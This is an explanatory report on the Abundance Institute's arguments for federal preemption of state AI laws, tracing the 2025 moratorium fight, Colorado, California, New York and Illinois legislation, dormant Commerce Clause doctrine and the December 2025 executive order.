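# The Abundance Institute's case for federal preemption of state AI regulation

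## The institute and the dispute over who regulates AI

The Abundance Institute is a Utah nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, starting with artificial intelligence and energy. Since March 2025, its staff have argued that the United States needs one national set of rules for AI, and that Congress should override many of the rules that states have passed or proposed. Lawyers call it preemption when federal law displaces state law.

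Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) set out both sides of the dispute in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Supporters of preemption say that innovation will suffer if AI companies face a patchwork of differing state rules. Opponents say that AI is changing too fast for anyone to settle on a single rule yet, and that states already regulate many of the fields where people use it, from policing to education.

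Even some opponents accept that Congress has the power to preempt state AI laws. Public First Action, a political group, has fought attempts to do so, but an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu quotes the group's Carson as calling preemption "a natural part of our constitutional order", provided that the federal government first produces a comprehensive approach. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much state law Congress should remove and what should replace it.

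### The people and the money

Christopher Koopman, a lawyer, founded the institute and is its chief executive. In the University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*, he recalls asking himself whether he wanted to keep observing the problems of technology policy or fix them. The same article puts the staff at 12. The institute's LinkedIn profile gives 2024 as the founding year, which is consistent with Chilson filing comments with a federal agency on the institute's behalf by March of that year. In March 2025, the university announced a formal affiliation, as Deseret News' *University of Utah partners with Abundance Institute* (2025) reported. According to the University of Utah, the institute received office space and a new official name, the "Abundance Institute at the University of Utah".

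Neil Chilson, the institute's head of AI policy, is its main voice on preemption. He is a lawyer, computer scientist and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection and antitrust agency, according to *About Neil* (2025), the biography he gave to a House committee. *Neil Chilson*, his biography at the International Center for Law & Economics, gives his FTC title as "acting chief technologist". Taylor Barkley, the director of public policy, has worked extensively on technology policy in the states, according to the Beacon Center's *Taylor Barkley*.

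All three men came to the institute from the Center for Growth and Opportunity in Utah, which Koopman had directed, according to *Christopher Koopman*, published by the center. Before that, Chilson and Barkley had worked at Stand Together, the philanthropic network associated with the industrialist Charles Koch.

Much of the institute's money comes from the same network. Stand Together Trust's *2024 Form 990 Public Disclosure Copy* (2025), a tax return under the trust's legal name, The Seminar Network, Inc., lists a $5,720,600 grant to the institute for general operating costs. Civic Intelligence's *Utah Nonprofit Organizations*, a directory of nonprofit filings, puts the institute's 2024 revenue at $7,096,663. The grant equals about four-fifths of that revenue, though the two organizations may have recorded it in different periods. The trust lists the Charles Koch Foundation as a related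 organization. In its grant letters, the trust forbids recipients to spend the money on lobbying or politics.

None of this settles whether the argument for preemption is sound. The trust gave about $132 million to more than 200 organizations that year, including the Carnegie Endowment, which published Fu and Phillips-Robins's fairly skeptical study. But Carnegie received $214,600, a small sum for an organization of its size, whereas the institute would have been very different without its grant. As one would reasonably expect, the institute's staff start from a presumption against regulation. *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape* (Chilson 2025), testimony to a House subcommittee in April 2025, called overregulation the biggest threat to competition in AI.

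*Comment on Request for Information* (Chilson and Smith, 2025) is the first full statement of the proposals. It is a reply, dated March 14, 2025, to a White House request for ideas. Josh T. Smith is the institute's energy policy lead. The comment has the institute's name at the top, but directly below is a notice that the views are the authors' own and "do not necessarily reflect those of the Abundance Institute". Chilson put the same notice in a footnote to his April testimony. The arguments in these documents therefore belong to Chilson, or to Chilson and Smith. They are "the institute's case" only in the loose sense that its head of AI policy makes them publicly as part of his job.

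### Who can override a state law

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Congress can explicitly override state law in a statute, which is called express preemption. For example, the 1978 law that deregulated the airlines barred states from enacting rules relating to airline "rates, routes, or services".

Preemption can also be implied. Even when no clause in the statute covers the case, a court can find that federal law overrides a state law because nobody could obey both, because the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do, or because federal regulation already covers the whole subject. In 2000, for example, the Supreme Court rejected a state-law suit against Honda over a car without a driver's airbag because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers phase airbags in. A federal AI statute with no preemption clause might therefore still displace some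 state rules, but companies would have to wait for years of litigation to learn which.

Congress needs a source of authority to preempt state AI laws, and the obvious one is the Commerce Clause, which gives it power to regulate commerce among the states. Congress overrode state rules on vehicle pollution in 1967, for example, and let only California seek a waiver.

Courts also read the same clause as a limit on the states even where Congress has passed no law. This doctrine, called the dormant Commerce Clause, forbids state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it unduly. In 2005, the Supreme Court struck down Michigan and New York laws that let in-state wineries ship wine to customers' homes but denied out-of-state wineries the same terms. An AI law that treats developers from every state alike is harder to challenge under this doctrine, and the dispute over how much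 harder became prominent in the second half of 2025.

Preemption proposals commonly exempt generally applicable law, which applies whether or not AI is involved. For example, a lender who rejects applicants because of their race breaks civil rights law whether a loan officer or a model scored the application.

A state legislature can repeal its own law. Congress can override a state law by statute, and a federal agency can do so by regulation if Congress has given it that authority. A court can hold a state law invalid and block its enforcement, but only after someone with a real stake has sued. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, because an order directs only the executive branch. It can tell the Attorney General to support lawsuits, or tell agencies to attach conditions to federal money where a statute allows it. Chilson and Smith asked for measures of both kinds in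 March 2025.

As Fu and Phillips-Robins point out, the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not simply forbid states to legislate in a field; the federal scheme has to regulate private actors. In the leading case, *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorizing sports betting. But in the same opinion the Court approved of the 1978 airline law, reasoning that its ban on state regulation in effect gave airlines a right to operate free of state rules. A preemption statute for AI probably has to do something comparable, by placing federal duties on AI companies or by giving them a federal right.

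Fu and Phillips-Robins reviewed a century of new technologies and found that when Congress preempts state law, it typically supplies a federal replacement, and that it rarely takes over an entire policy area.

### What the states have passed

Figures for state AI legislation differ a great deal, mostly because some people count bills and others count laws. Chilson and Smith wrote that legislatures were considering more than 700 AI bills at the end of February 2025, and would probably top 1,000 by the end of their sessions. They took the number from MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation. These are bills that somebody introduced, and most bills in any legislature die. For laws, Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count by New York University's Center on Tech Policy: 41 states enacted 107 of them in 2024. (The two figures come from different years, so dividing one by the other gives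 no usable passage rate.)

Most of the 107 were narrow. Twenty-two states acted against AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery, and 17 restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Sixteen set up bodies to study AI in government and society, without regulating anyone. Only Colorado placed significant requirements on the development of AI systems in general. The bill count is therefore weak evidence that state rules conflict now, and better evidence that they may conflict in the future. Fu and Phillips-Robins concede that if several of the bills pending in 2025 created overlapping duties, they would work less well than a single federal standard.

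The laws in dispute differ in whether they bind developers, who build AI models, or deployers, who use them in products or services. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for federal rules is strongest for developers, because a large model is expensive to build, cheap to serve to each additional customer, and much the same in every state. The case is weaker for screening mortgage applicants, an area where states have long experience and local variation may do more good than harm.

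Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, applies to both groups. It covers AI systems that make "consequential" decisions about people in areas such as housing, employment, health care and education. It requires, among other things, extensive documentation, assessments of the risk of racial, gender and political bias, and reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination. The law is novel partly because its duties apply to the software's developer before anyone has used the software. Courts normally find liability for discrimination after it has happened, and mainly against the employer or landlord responsible.

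Chilson and Smith described Colorado's 2024 AI law as one "that no one knows how to implement". That is an exaggeration, but Governor Polis did have reservations, and they could cite his signing letter. He called a special session in August 2025 to consider amendments, but legislators could not agree on any and postponed the start date to June 30, 2026. In September 2025 the state's leaders were still considering revisions. A regular legislative session fell between then and the new start date, so the 2024 text may not match Colorado's rules in December 2026. Other states had so far declined to copy the law. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025, and Texas heavily cut its own bill before enacting it.

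California covered some of the same ground through privacy law. In September 2025 the state completed regulations for businesses that use automated systems to make significant decisions about people, such as whether to lend to them or hire them. A business has to give notice beforehand and, with exceptions, let people opt out. The regulations gave businesses already using such systems until January 1, 2027 to comply, so under that timetable the duties did not yet apply to them in early December 2026. Because the regulations rest on California's general consumer privacy statute, a federal preemption clause barring state "AI laws" might or might not cover them.

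California's SB 53 applies only to developers of the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, summarizes it as transparency requirements, safety disclosures, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047, the 2024 California bill on extreme risks that Newsom vetoed and that supporters of preemption still bring up.

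New York's RAISE Act was also weakened before it became law. The original bill would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an "unreasonable" risk of deadly or costly incidents. Before signing it in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to agree to weaker reporting requirements and smaller penalties, which brought the bill closer to California's law. The article from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu adds that Leading the Future, a political group with AI-industry funding, came to support the final law while spending about $8 million against Alex Bores, the legislator who had pushed for the stronger version. The amended act's start date is January 1, 2027.

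By early August 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker had signed an AI accountability law. According to Knapp, the law built on the California and New York efforts and was explicitly meant to advance a state-led national standard while Congress did nothing.

Knapp works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for state and federal AI safety legislation, and he takes the Illinois law as evidence against the patchwork complaint. He argues that states are more likely to arrive at a de facto national standard than at fifty conflicting regimes. He seems to be right so far about frontier developers. His argument is weaker for automated decisions, where Colorado and California took quite different approaches.

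But supporters of preemption also object that a few large Democratic states should not decide AI policy for the whole country, and convergence among state laws strengthens that objection. Fu and Phillips-Robins take it seriously as a reason for Congress to act, but only if the leading state's rule is flawed and has a real chance of becoming the national standard in practice. In September 2025 they thought no state was close to that. Since New York and Illinois acted, transparency rules look much closer to becoming the national standard, so the remaining dispute is whether those rules are any good.

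## March to July 2025: the first proposals and the failed moratorium

### What the institute asked the White House to do

In their comment of March 14, 2025, Chilson and Smith put state AI laws at the top of their list of problems for the White House to solve. They proposed an executive order, federal legislation and support for a lawsuit.

The "anti-patchwork" order would declare that the country should have one regulatory regime for AI, and that it should be "light touch, permissionless, and innovator-led". It would also do five more specific things:

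- Commit the federal government to use-based regulation, meaning rules on what people do with AI and not on how developers build models.
- Have agencies, including the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Education, issue guidance on when a state's AI rules would make it ineligible for federal money. The comment names the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes semiconductor factories, and the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a fund for extending internet service.
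- Move projects in states with "AI-friendly" rules to the front of the line for federal permits. A company choosing where to put a data center would then have a reason to avoid the stricter states.
- Declare federal contractors that sell AI exempt from state AI rules that would hinder their work on the contract.
- Have the FTC send comments to state legislatures on how their AI bills would affect competition.

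Only the contractor exemption would displace state law directly, which an executive order probably cannot do. The other items work by persuasion or pressure, and the threat to federal funds is the strongest of them. (President Trump's executive order of December 2025 returned to broadband money as leverage.)

Chilson and Smith sketched three approaches for Congress. One, a "negative liability" law, would limit developers' liability for damage that third parties cause with a general-purpose model. If a fraudster used a chatbot to write scam emails, for example, the victim could still sue the fraudster but would have little or no claim against the company that built the model. This idea became the center of a dispute over immunity in 2026.

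A safe harbor law would list light-touch practices and exempt any developer that followed them from other federal and state regulatory requirements. How much the law would deregulate depends almost entirely on that list, which the comment does not include.

The third model, a "right to compute", came from a bill then before the Montana legislature. Any government restriction on privately owning or using computing power for lawful purposes would have to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. Courts apply much the same test to laws that restrict speech because of its content, and few laws pass it. A state law requiring licenses for large training runs would probably fail.

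Finally, the Attorney General would prepare a brief and a strategy to support a private lawsuit under the dormant Commerce Clause, and the administration would publicize its willingness to back such cases. Even without a lawsuit, the publicity might make legislators hesitate to pass a bill that the Justice Department has promised to oppose in court.

### The argument for regulating uses

Chilson and Smith base their case on the claim that AI models are general-purpose software with "no inherent consumer risks until applied to specific purposes". They argue that developers cannot foresee everything other people will do with a model, so broad liability would push developers to restrict useful tools and limit the topics that models cover. Small and open-source developers would suffer most, they argue, because they can least afford litigation. As an example of a better approach, they cite a New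 York deepfake law that targets people who create and distribute harmful images, not the developers of image generators.

Chilson took the argument to Congress a few weeks later. At the House Oversight Committee's April 1 hearing, *America's AI Moonshot* (2025), he said that governments have traditionally regulated software indirectly, through its uses. Medical devices contain software, and cars are "rolling computers", but the rules apply to the device and the car. He argued that regulating uses keeps the law close to the harm and avoids unintended consequences. He also cited Utah's AI act as a model because it extended ordinary consumer protection to AI and created a regulatory sandbox, in which a company can get temporary relief from some rules while it works with the regulator. Utah's first sandbox agreement was with ElizaChat, a mental wellness app for teenagers.

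The next day he criticized rules on models more harshly. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he told a second subcommittee that states were trying to make companies guarantee that a model could never hurt anybody, and that such a rule would be impossible to comply with or enforce. Another witness, Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, also urged Congress to consider preemption.

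The use-based argument is persuasive for most consumer harms, but weaker where the user cannot be deterred. A rule on use will not deter someone who wants help making a biological weapon, and the developer may be the only party able to make the model refuse. The argument also supports less preemption than it was meant to. If uses are the right thing to regulate, there is a case for overriding the few state laws that regulate model development, but little case for overriding the many that regulate use.

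Chilson's written testimony for April 2 added an economic argument. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that regulation often serves established firms, which use their political influence to shape rules that keep competitors out. Compliance costs can have the same effect without any lobbying, because a large company can spread its legal costs over far more customers than a startup. Chilson presented AI as a market with a lot of competition that regulation could reduce. He pointed out that 11 developers had reached the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 model in 2024, and that the largest cloud provider had only about 30% of its market.

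The point about compliance costs is sound, at least for laws that apply to small firms. Stigler's theory of political influence fits the state AI laws less well, since AI-industry money later went into fighting the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. The theory also applies to federal rules. The testimony proposes that Congress create a safe harbor exempting whoever follows an approved list of practices, and incumbents would want to help write such a rule.

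### The text of the moratorium

On May 11, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee released a much blunter measure in its part of a large budget bill. Section 43201 mostly concerned federal computer systems, for which it provided $500 million, according to AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025). Subsection (c) contained the moratorium, which barred states and their political subdivisions for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" the technologies it covered, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper.

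Those technologies were AI models, AI systems and "automated decision systems" that had "entered into interstate commerce", as Haykel (2025) explains in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, an analysis for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The last category was very broad and would seem to include conventional credit scores. It covered any computational process based on machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making".

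The sentence that Tech Policy Press (2025) quoted from the first release did not include the phrase about interstate commerce. The phrase mattered because it probably protected laws on a state government's own use of AI. Haykel thought that New Hampshire's ban on state agencies using AI to manipulate or surveil the public would survive for this reason.

States could still enforce laws whose main purpose was to remove obstacles to AI or streamline permits, as well as requirements that came from federal law. The House version also spared provisions that carried criminal penalties. The most important exception was for generally applicable law. According to Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025), a law's requirements had to be "imposed in the same manner" on non-AI systems that "provide comparable functions".

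The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, as Hendrix and Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*.

### The Demand Progress letter

By then more than 140 organizations had signed Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter to Congress dated May 19. Chilson published a rebuttal within days. Lichfield (2025) quotes several of its main points in *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*.

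The letter calls the moratorium a "total immunity provision" and says that even a company that deliberately designed an algorithm to cause foreseeable harm would be "unaccountable to lawmakers and the public". Chilson replied that ordinary tort and consumer protection law would still apply, and that such deliberate design would probably lead to civil liability, and perhaps criminal liability, in most states. He was right about this, because the moratorium has exceptions for generally applicable law and criminal penalties. The letter itself later discusses enforcing tort and antidiscrimination law, which would make no sense if immunity were total.

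Demand Progress and its co-signers also claimed that protections for civil rights and children's privacy "would be invalidated", while Chilson said that civil rights and privacy laws would be "completely unaffected". Both claims were too broad. A general ban on racial discrimination in lending would have remained in force. But Haykel thought the moratorium might have blocked Texas's privacy law, which lets people opt out of certain automated profiling, and a Connecticut law that restricts the profiling of minors.

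The letter's evidence on enforcement by state attorneys general partly supports Chilson. The letter says the moratorium would bar actions the attorneys general had shown interest in, but the California and Massachusetts documents in its footnotes are advisories on how existing state law applies to AI. Most of that law would have stayed in effect under the moratorium.

The signatories' argument about information was better. They wrote that in many cases the moratorium would make it "virtually impossible" for regulators to see enough of an AI system to enforce even general laws. A rejected job applicant who does not know that software scored her has little reason to suspect discrimination, and so may never bring the lawsuit that Chilson says she could bring. Because a court can order a company to hand over documents only after somebody has sued, pointing out that tort law still exists does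 not answer this argument.

Chilson conceded that some requirements to tell customers they are talking to an AI might be affected, but he wrote that states could save them by requiring "all similar systems, AI or not, to disclose key characteristics".

### Rewriting a chatbot law

Utah's act requires, roughly, that any business with an AI chatbot tell customers they are talking to an AI. National Law Review lists a California law on chatbot disclosure among those that the moratorium would affect.

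Such a chatbot is software that operates using AI, so it is a covered system, and the duty to disclose is a requirement on it. No federal law imposes the duty, and the duty does nothing to speed up deployment. Nor is it generally applicable, because a business with an old-fashioned phone menu has no equivalent obligation. The state could not enforce the rule for ten years. (Under the House text it could perhaps have kept the rule by making violations a crime, which is an odd thing for a deregulatory bill to encourage.)

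Now suppose the legislature follows Chilson's advice and requires any business that serves customers through an automated system to tell them at the start that no human is answering. This covers the AI chatbot, the phone menu, and an older program that matches keywords to canned replies. The same duty applies to all three, and their functions are comparable, so the law has a good claim to the exception.

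The legislature has to draft the law carefully. If it kept the words "you are talking to an AI", the keyword program could not truthfully display them, and the duty would again fall on AI alone. A court might also suspect that the neutral wording was meant to hide a rule aimed at AI. Haykel sees a similar problem with Maine's limits on facial surveillance. They name a technology other than AI, but facial recognition overlaps so heavily with AI that a court could reasonably rule either way. A neutral chatbot law would raise much the same problem as AI replaces the older chatbots.

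Chilson was probably right that a state could keep this protection, though his phrase "easily tweaked" is optimistic. The legislature would have to pass a new law, which would impose a duty on businesses with phone menus that nobody had thought necessary, and the old law would be unenforceable in the meantime.

### Would existing law have been enough?

Chilson claimed more broadly that existing law already deals with most of the harms that worry people about AI. Haykel's review of 16 enacted state laws offers a way to test that claim. He judged that the moratorium would likely void six of them, might void eight and was unlikely to void two. His employer had signed the Demand Progress letter, so he was not neutral, but he grants that preemption could help startups by lowering compliance costs, and he flags the doubtful cases.

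The six likely casualties have something in common. All of them make somebody produce information that general law usually does not require:

| State law | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Illinois HB 3773 | Employers must tell workers when they use AI in employment decisions, and must not use it in ways that discriminate |
| Illinois HB 2557 | Employers must notify job applicants and get their consent before AI evaluates a video interview |
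| Utah SB 149 | Businesses must disclose generative AI to consumers in some circumstances |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care against discrimination, with impact assessments |
| California SB 942 | Providers of generative AI must label content and offer free detection tools |
| California AB 2013 | Developers must publish a summary of their training data |

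Existing law addresses harms fairly well. As Lichfield points out, Illinois hardly needed a new statute to prohibit racial discrimination by hiring algorithms. But existing law does much less to make companies reveal what their systems do, and Chilson's rewriting method does not always help. It works for chatbots because non-AI chatbots exist, but it is hard to think of a non-AI product that does what a language model does and also has training data to disclose. The institute might not regret losing disclosure rules, but in that case it would be arguing that they are unnecessary, not that existing law already serves their purpose.

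On April 1, Chilson told Congress to build on Utah's law, but seven weeks later he defended a moratorium that would probably have voided its disclosure and liability provisions. The law's sandbox would presumably have survived.

Lichfield also worries about harms that no existing law covers, because AI is too general a technology for anyone to predict all its uses. He would accept a moratorium on rules for developers but let states regulate uses freely. He compares most state AI laws to speed limits, which govern how people drive, and says few resemble rules on what cars Ford may build. His position fits Chilson's own premise, that regulation should target uses, better than the House bill did.

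Supporters of a moratorium could point to the 1978 airline law as a precedent for removing state rules without adding federal ones. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) accepts that deregulatory preemption can be wise but thinks the comparison shows how extreme the moratorium was. After 1978, states kept their laws on matters such as damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilot licensing. An airline law as broad as the moratorium would have overridden almost every state rule about airplanes. Congress had also seen decades of aviation regulation, so it had a good idea of what it was removing.

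The exception for generally applicable law narrows the gap somewhat, since an ordinary negligence suit over lost luggage would survive under either approach. (Bullock describes this exception as a later amendment, but it was already in the House-passed text.) But a gap remains, because the 1978 law left many aviation-specific state rules in force, while the moratorium singled out AI-specific rules for removal. Bullock concedes that bad early rules can be hard to undo, which is the best reason for preempting early. He adds that the state AI laws in effect when he wrote, in November 2025, placed no significant burden on developers or deployers.

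### Defeat in the Senate

The Senate Commerce Committee released its own version on June 5. It dropped the exception for criminal penalties and, instead of banning state AI regulation outright, required states that wanted BEAD funds to pause theirs. In principle, a state could keep its AI laws by giving up the money. In March, Chilson and Smith had suggested using BEAD, though there is no evidence that the senators got the idea from them. Tying the moratorium to federal spending also helped it fit Senate rules, which limit budget bills of this type to budgetary matters.

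But the change created new opponents. Some Republicans objected to putting popular internet grants at risk, and others thought their own states had valuable AI laws, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). A bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general had already opposed the House version, including the Republican attorney general of Utah, the institute's home state. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders led a letter of opposition from a majority of Republican governors, PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reported. But Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, was "generally supportive" of a moratorium that would give Congress time to find a national solution, his spokesman told the privacy association IAPP for *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*.

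Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Tennessee had a law against unauthorized AI imitations of a person's voice or likeness, which Haykel thought the moratorium might void. According to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025), Blackburn then abandoned the deal, and she, Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, and Republican Susan Collins offered an amendment to remove the provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1. The tally overstates the opposition to preemption, since it must include senators who had been willing to support some version of the moratorium while it could still pass.

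A day later the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, posted an op-ed from The Washington Times by one of its directors and Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute. In *AI Regulation's State-by-State Chaos Shows the Need for Federal Leadership*, Longe and Barkley (2025) treat the moratorium as still pending, so they probably wrote the op-ed before the vote. They argue that state officials who can organize across state lines to oppose preemption should be able to coordinate on AI rules, and that the officials' opposition proves Congress must act. The argument is weak, because officials would also oppose a bad preemption bill, and agreeing to oppose one bill is far easier than agreeing on fifty statutes.

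The op-ed is clearer about the institute's position on existing law than Chilson's replies to the letter. States could still prosecute fraud, discrimination and privacy violations, and could pass new technology-neutral laws. Longe and Barkley also praise the European Union for giving companies one set of AI rules. But the EU did so by enacting extensive regulation of its own, which the moratorium did not propose and which Chilson had criticized in April. Bullock thinks any new moratorium would have a realistic chance only if it came with substantive federal AI policy, because outside the budget process it would need votes from at least seven Democratic senators.

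## July 2025 to January 2026: the interstate-commerce argument and the executive order

After the Senate removed the moratorium, supporters of preemption relied more on the claim that AI is a national market. Defenders of state AI laws often describe the states as laboratories, where legislators can try a policy without risk to the rest of the country. Chilson replied that a state's policy stops being an experiment when its effects reach other states. "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment," he said in *Strangling AI, One State at a Time* (Nicastro, 2025), an article in the October issue of the libertarian magazine Reason.

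Kevin Frazier, a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, and Adam Thierer developed the argument at more length in an early 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, the free-market think tank where Thierer works. Both wrote in their own names, not their employers'. Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People in every state use the same AI models, wherever the developer trained them.
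2. A developer cannot cheaply build a separate version for each state.
3. Developers therefore follow the strictest state that is too large to abandon, and its legislators end up setting the rule for people who never elected them.
4. Congress, which the whole country elects, should therefore decide.

The first premise is true, but the second is only partly true. Frazier and Thierer write that even the richest labs could not afford to train a model to two standards, let alone 50. Their footnote cites Thierer's own testimony to Congress. Training a frontier model is expensive, but a developer can obey most state AI laws without training a second one. California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure and reporting. If a law concerns a model's behavior, a developer can often give the finished model different instructions or filters for users in that state. The premise is strongest for a law that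 dictates how to train a model. Among enacted laws, Colorado's requirement that developers guard against discrimination probably comes closest.

Chilson's example is a poor fit for the interstate-commerce argument. He told Reason that California's privacy rules on automated decisions force nationwide companies to reengineer their products. But a lender, for example, knows where its applicants live, so it can offer the required notice and opt-out only to Californians. Building the opt-out costs money, and the lender may find it simpler to offer it everywhere, but California does not require that. The rules also govern how businesses use AI, the kind of regulation Chilson had recommended to Congress in April.

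People use the interstate-commerce argument to support two claims. The first is that Congress may override state AI laws, which hardly anyone disputes. Even a critic such as Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, writes that Congress "undoubtedly" has the authority to preempt some of them. The second, more ambitious claim is that judges should strike down state AI laws under the dormant Commerce Clause, although Congress has passed nothing. Chilson and Smith had asked the Attorney General to support a case of this kind. To strike down a law on that basis, a judge has to find that the state has violated the Constitution, not just that Congress would be the better body to decide.

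### Asking judges to act without Congress

The usual test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court held that a law with only incidental effects on interstate commerce is valid unless the burden is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Arizona had required cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there. The Court ruled against Arizona, whose only interest was in helping its own growers, and noted that the case did not involve a safety law.

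*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) is a bigger obstacle. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in tighter confinement than the state allowed, wherever the farm was. The producers objected that California was changing how farmers raised pigs across the country. This objection is close to the third premise above about AI models, and the producers lost. Bullock reads Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion to mean that state laws generally survive unless they purposely discriminate against out-of-state businesses.

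California's automated-decision rules would probably pass both tests. They don't discriminate against out-of-state businesses, because a bank in New York owes its Californian customers the same notice as a bank in Los Angeles. Under *Pike*, a challenger would have to show that the cost of notices and opt-outs clearly exceeds the benefit to Californians of the right to refuse an automated decision. To agree, a judge would have to put a value on that benefit and overrule the state's judgment of it.

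Bullock doubts that judges will do this. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued that laws such as New York's RAISE Act were unlikely to deliver their promised safety benefits. Bullock replies that this is a policy judgment and that New York's legislators reached the opposite conclusion. But he accepts that a state would probably violate the clause if it burdened out-of-state developers but exempted its own.

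Frazier and Thierer try to distinguish the pork case by arguing that a farmer can raise some pigs for California and the rest for everyone else, but a developer cannot divide a model that way. They prefer *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), in which the Court struck down Iowa's ban on 65-foot trucks. The case suits their argument because Iowa defended the ban as a safety measure and still lost. Iowa's rule also affected the whole journey, since a truck cannot change length at the state line.

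But the distinction depends on the second premise, so it helps only against laws that force a developer to change the model itself. It also assumes that the pork producers lost because they could separate their pigs. Frazier and Thierer write only that the Court "seemed to question" whether pig farming needed one national rule. Bullock thinks the absence of discrimination mattered more.

Judges were once more receptive to this kind of argument about the internet. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* (2026) discusses *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, in which a federal district court struck down a New York law on adult material online. Publishers at the time could not tell which readers were in New York, so they could obey the law only by changing what everyone saw. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), by contrast,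 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on certain pornography sites and acknowledged how much the internet had changed. The essay argues that companies can now locate users and switch features on or off by state, so the facts behind *Pataki* no longer hold.

This argument is persuasive for websites but less so for AI models. *Paxton* was a First Amendment case, as the essay admits, and checking a website visitor's age is much easier than retraining a model. The essay also accepts that a state law may be struck down where compliance is "genuinely infeasible". A developer would have a serious case if it could prove that it needed a second training run to satisfy one state, but general complaints about a patchwork of state laws would not be enough.

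Some supporters of preemption make the same distinction. In *After AI Executive Order, Taxpayer Watchdog Calls for Congressionally Enacted National AI*, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which wants a national framework, welcomed the idea of a federal task force to challenge unlawful state rules. But it urged the administration not to stretch the dormant Commerce Clause to cover state laws that are constitutional unless Congress overrides them.

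### One strict state or fifty different ones

The third premise, that one large state will set the rule for everyone, was mostly a prediction in 2025. Fu and Phillips-Robins saw no such state yet and thought Congress could respond quickly if one emerged. For example, Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food, and less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a statute replacing it with a far weaker federal standard. This example is reassuring only if Congress can agree on a replacement. Congress had just failed to agree on one for AI, and it failed again that December.

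Knapp concedes most of the third premise when he answers the patchwork complaint by pointing to convergence among the states. But it is hard to object to the same law both because one state dominates and because fifty states differ. Developers face something close to one standard if they all follow California and New York, and no single state is dictating to the rest if they really face fifty. Frazier and Thierer make both complaints, warning of "Algorithmic Articles of Confederation" and also objecting that Governor Hochul boasted of setting the "national standard" with the RAISE Act.

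Both can be right about different laws, since the convergence is mostly among rules for frontier developers. One of Knapp's examples, a New York law on disclosing AI-generated performers in advertisements, is a weak example of convergence because he calls it the first in the nation.

For frontier developers, the remaining objection is mainly about who makes the rules. Frazier and Thierer suggest that Congress let a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, establish guidelines similar to the California and New York laws. Companies would save little at first if the federal rules resembled the state ones. But legislators from the whole country could then change the rules, and if Congress also preempted state law, no state could add to them. This is a decent argument for a federal statute, but not a reason for a judge to strike down SB 53.

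### The defense bill and the leaked draft

President Trump complained on November 18, 2025 that state "overregulation" threatened AI investment. The next day his administration circulated a six-page draft order against state AI laws, as Hendrix (2025) reported in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*. Trump also asked Republicans in Congress to put preemption into the annual defense bill or pass it separately.

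Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) names Republican Representatives Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy among the opponents of preemption, and adds that the White House held back the draft order after Republicans objected to it on federalism grounds. In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, who had pushed for the preemption measure, conceded that the defense bill was not the "best place" for it, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. Trump signed a revised order on December 11.

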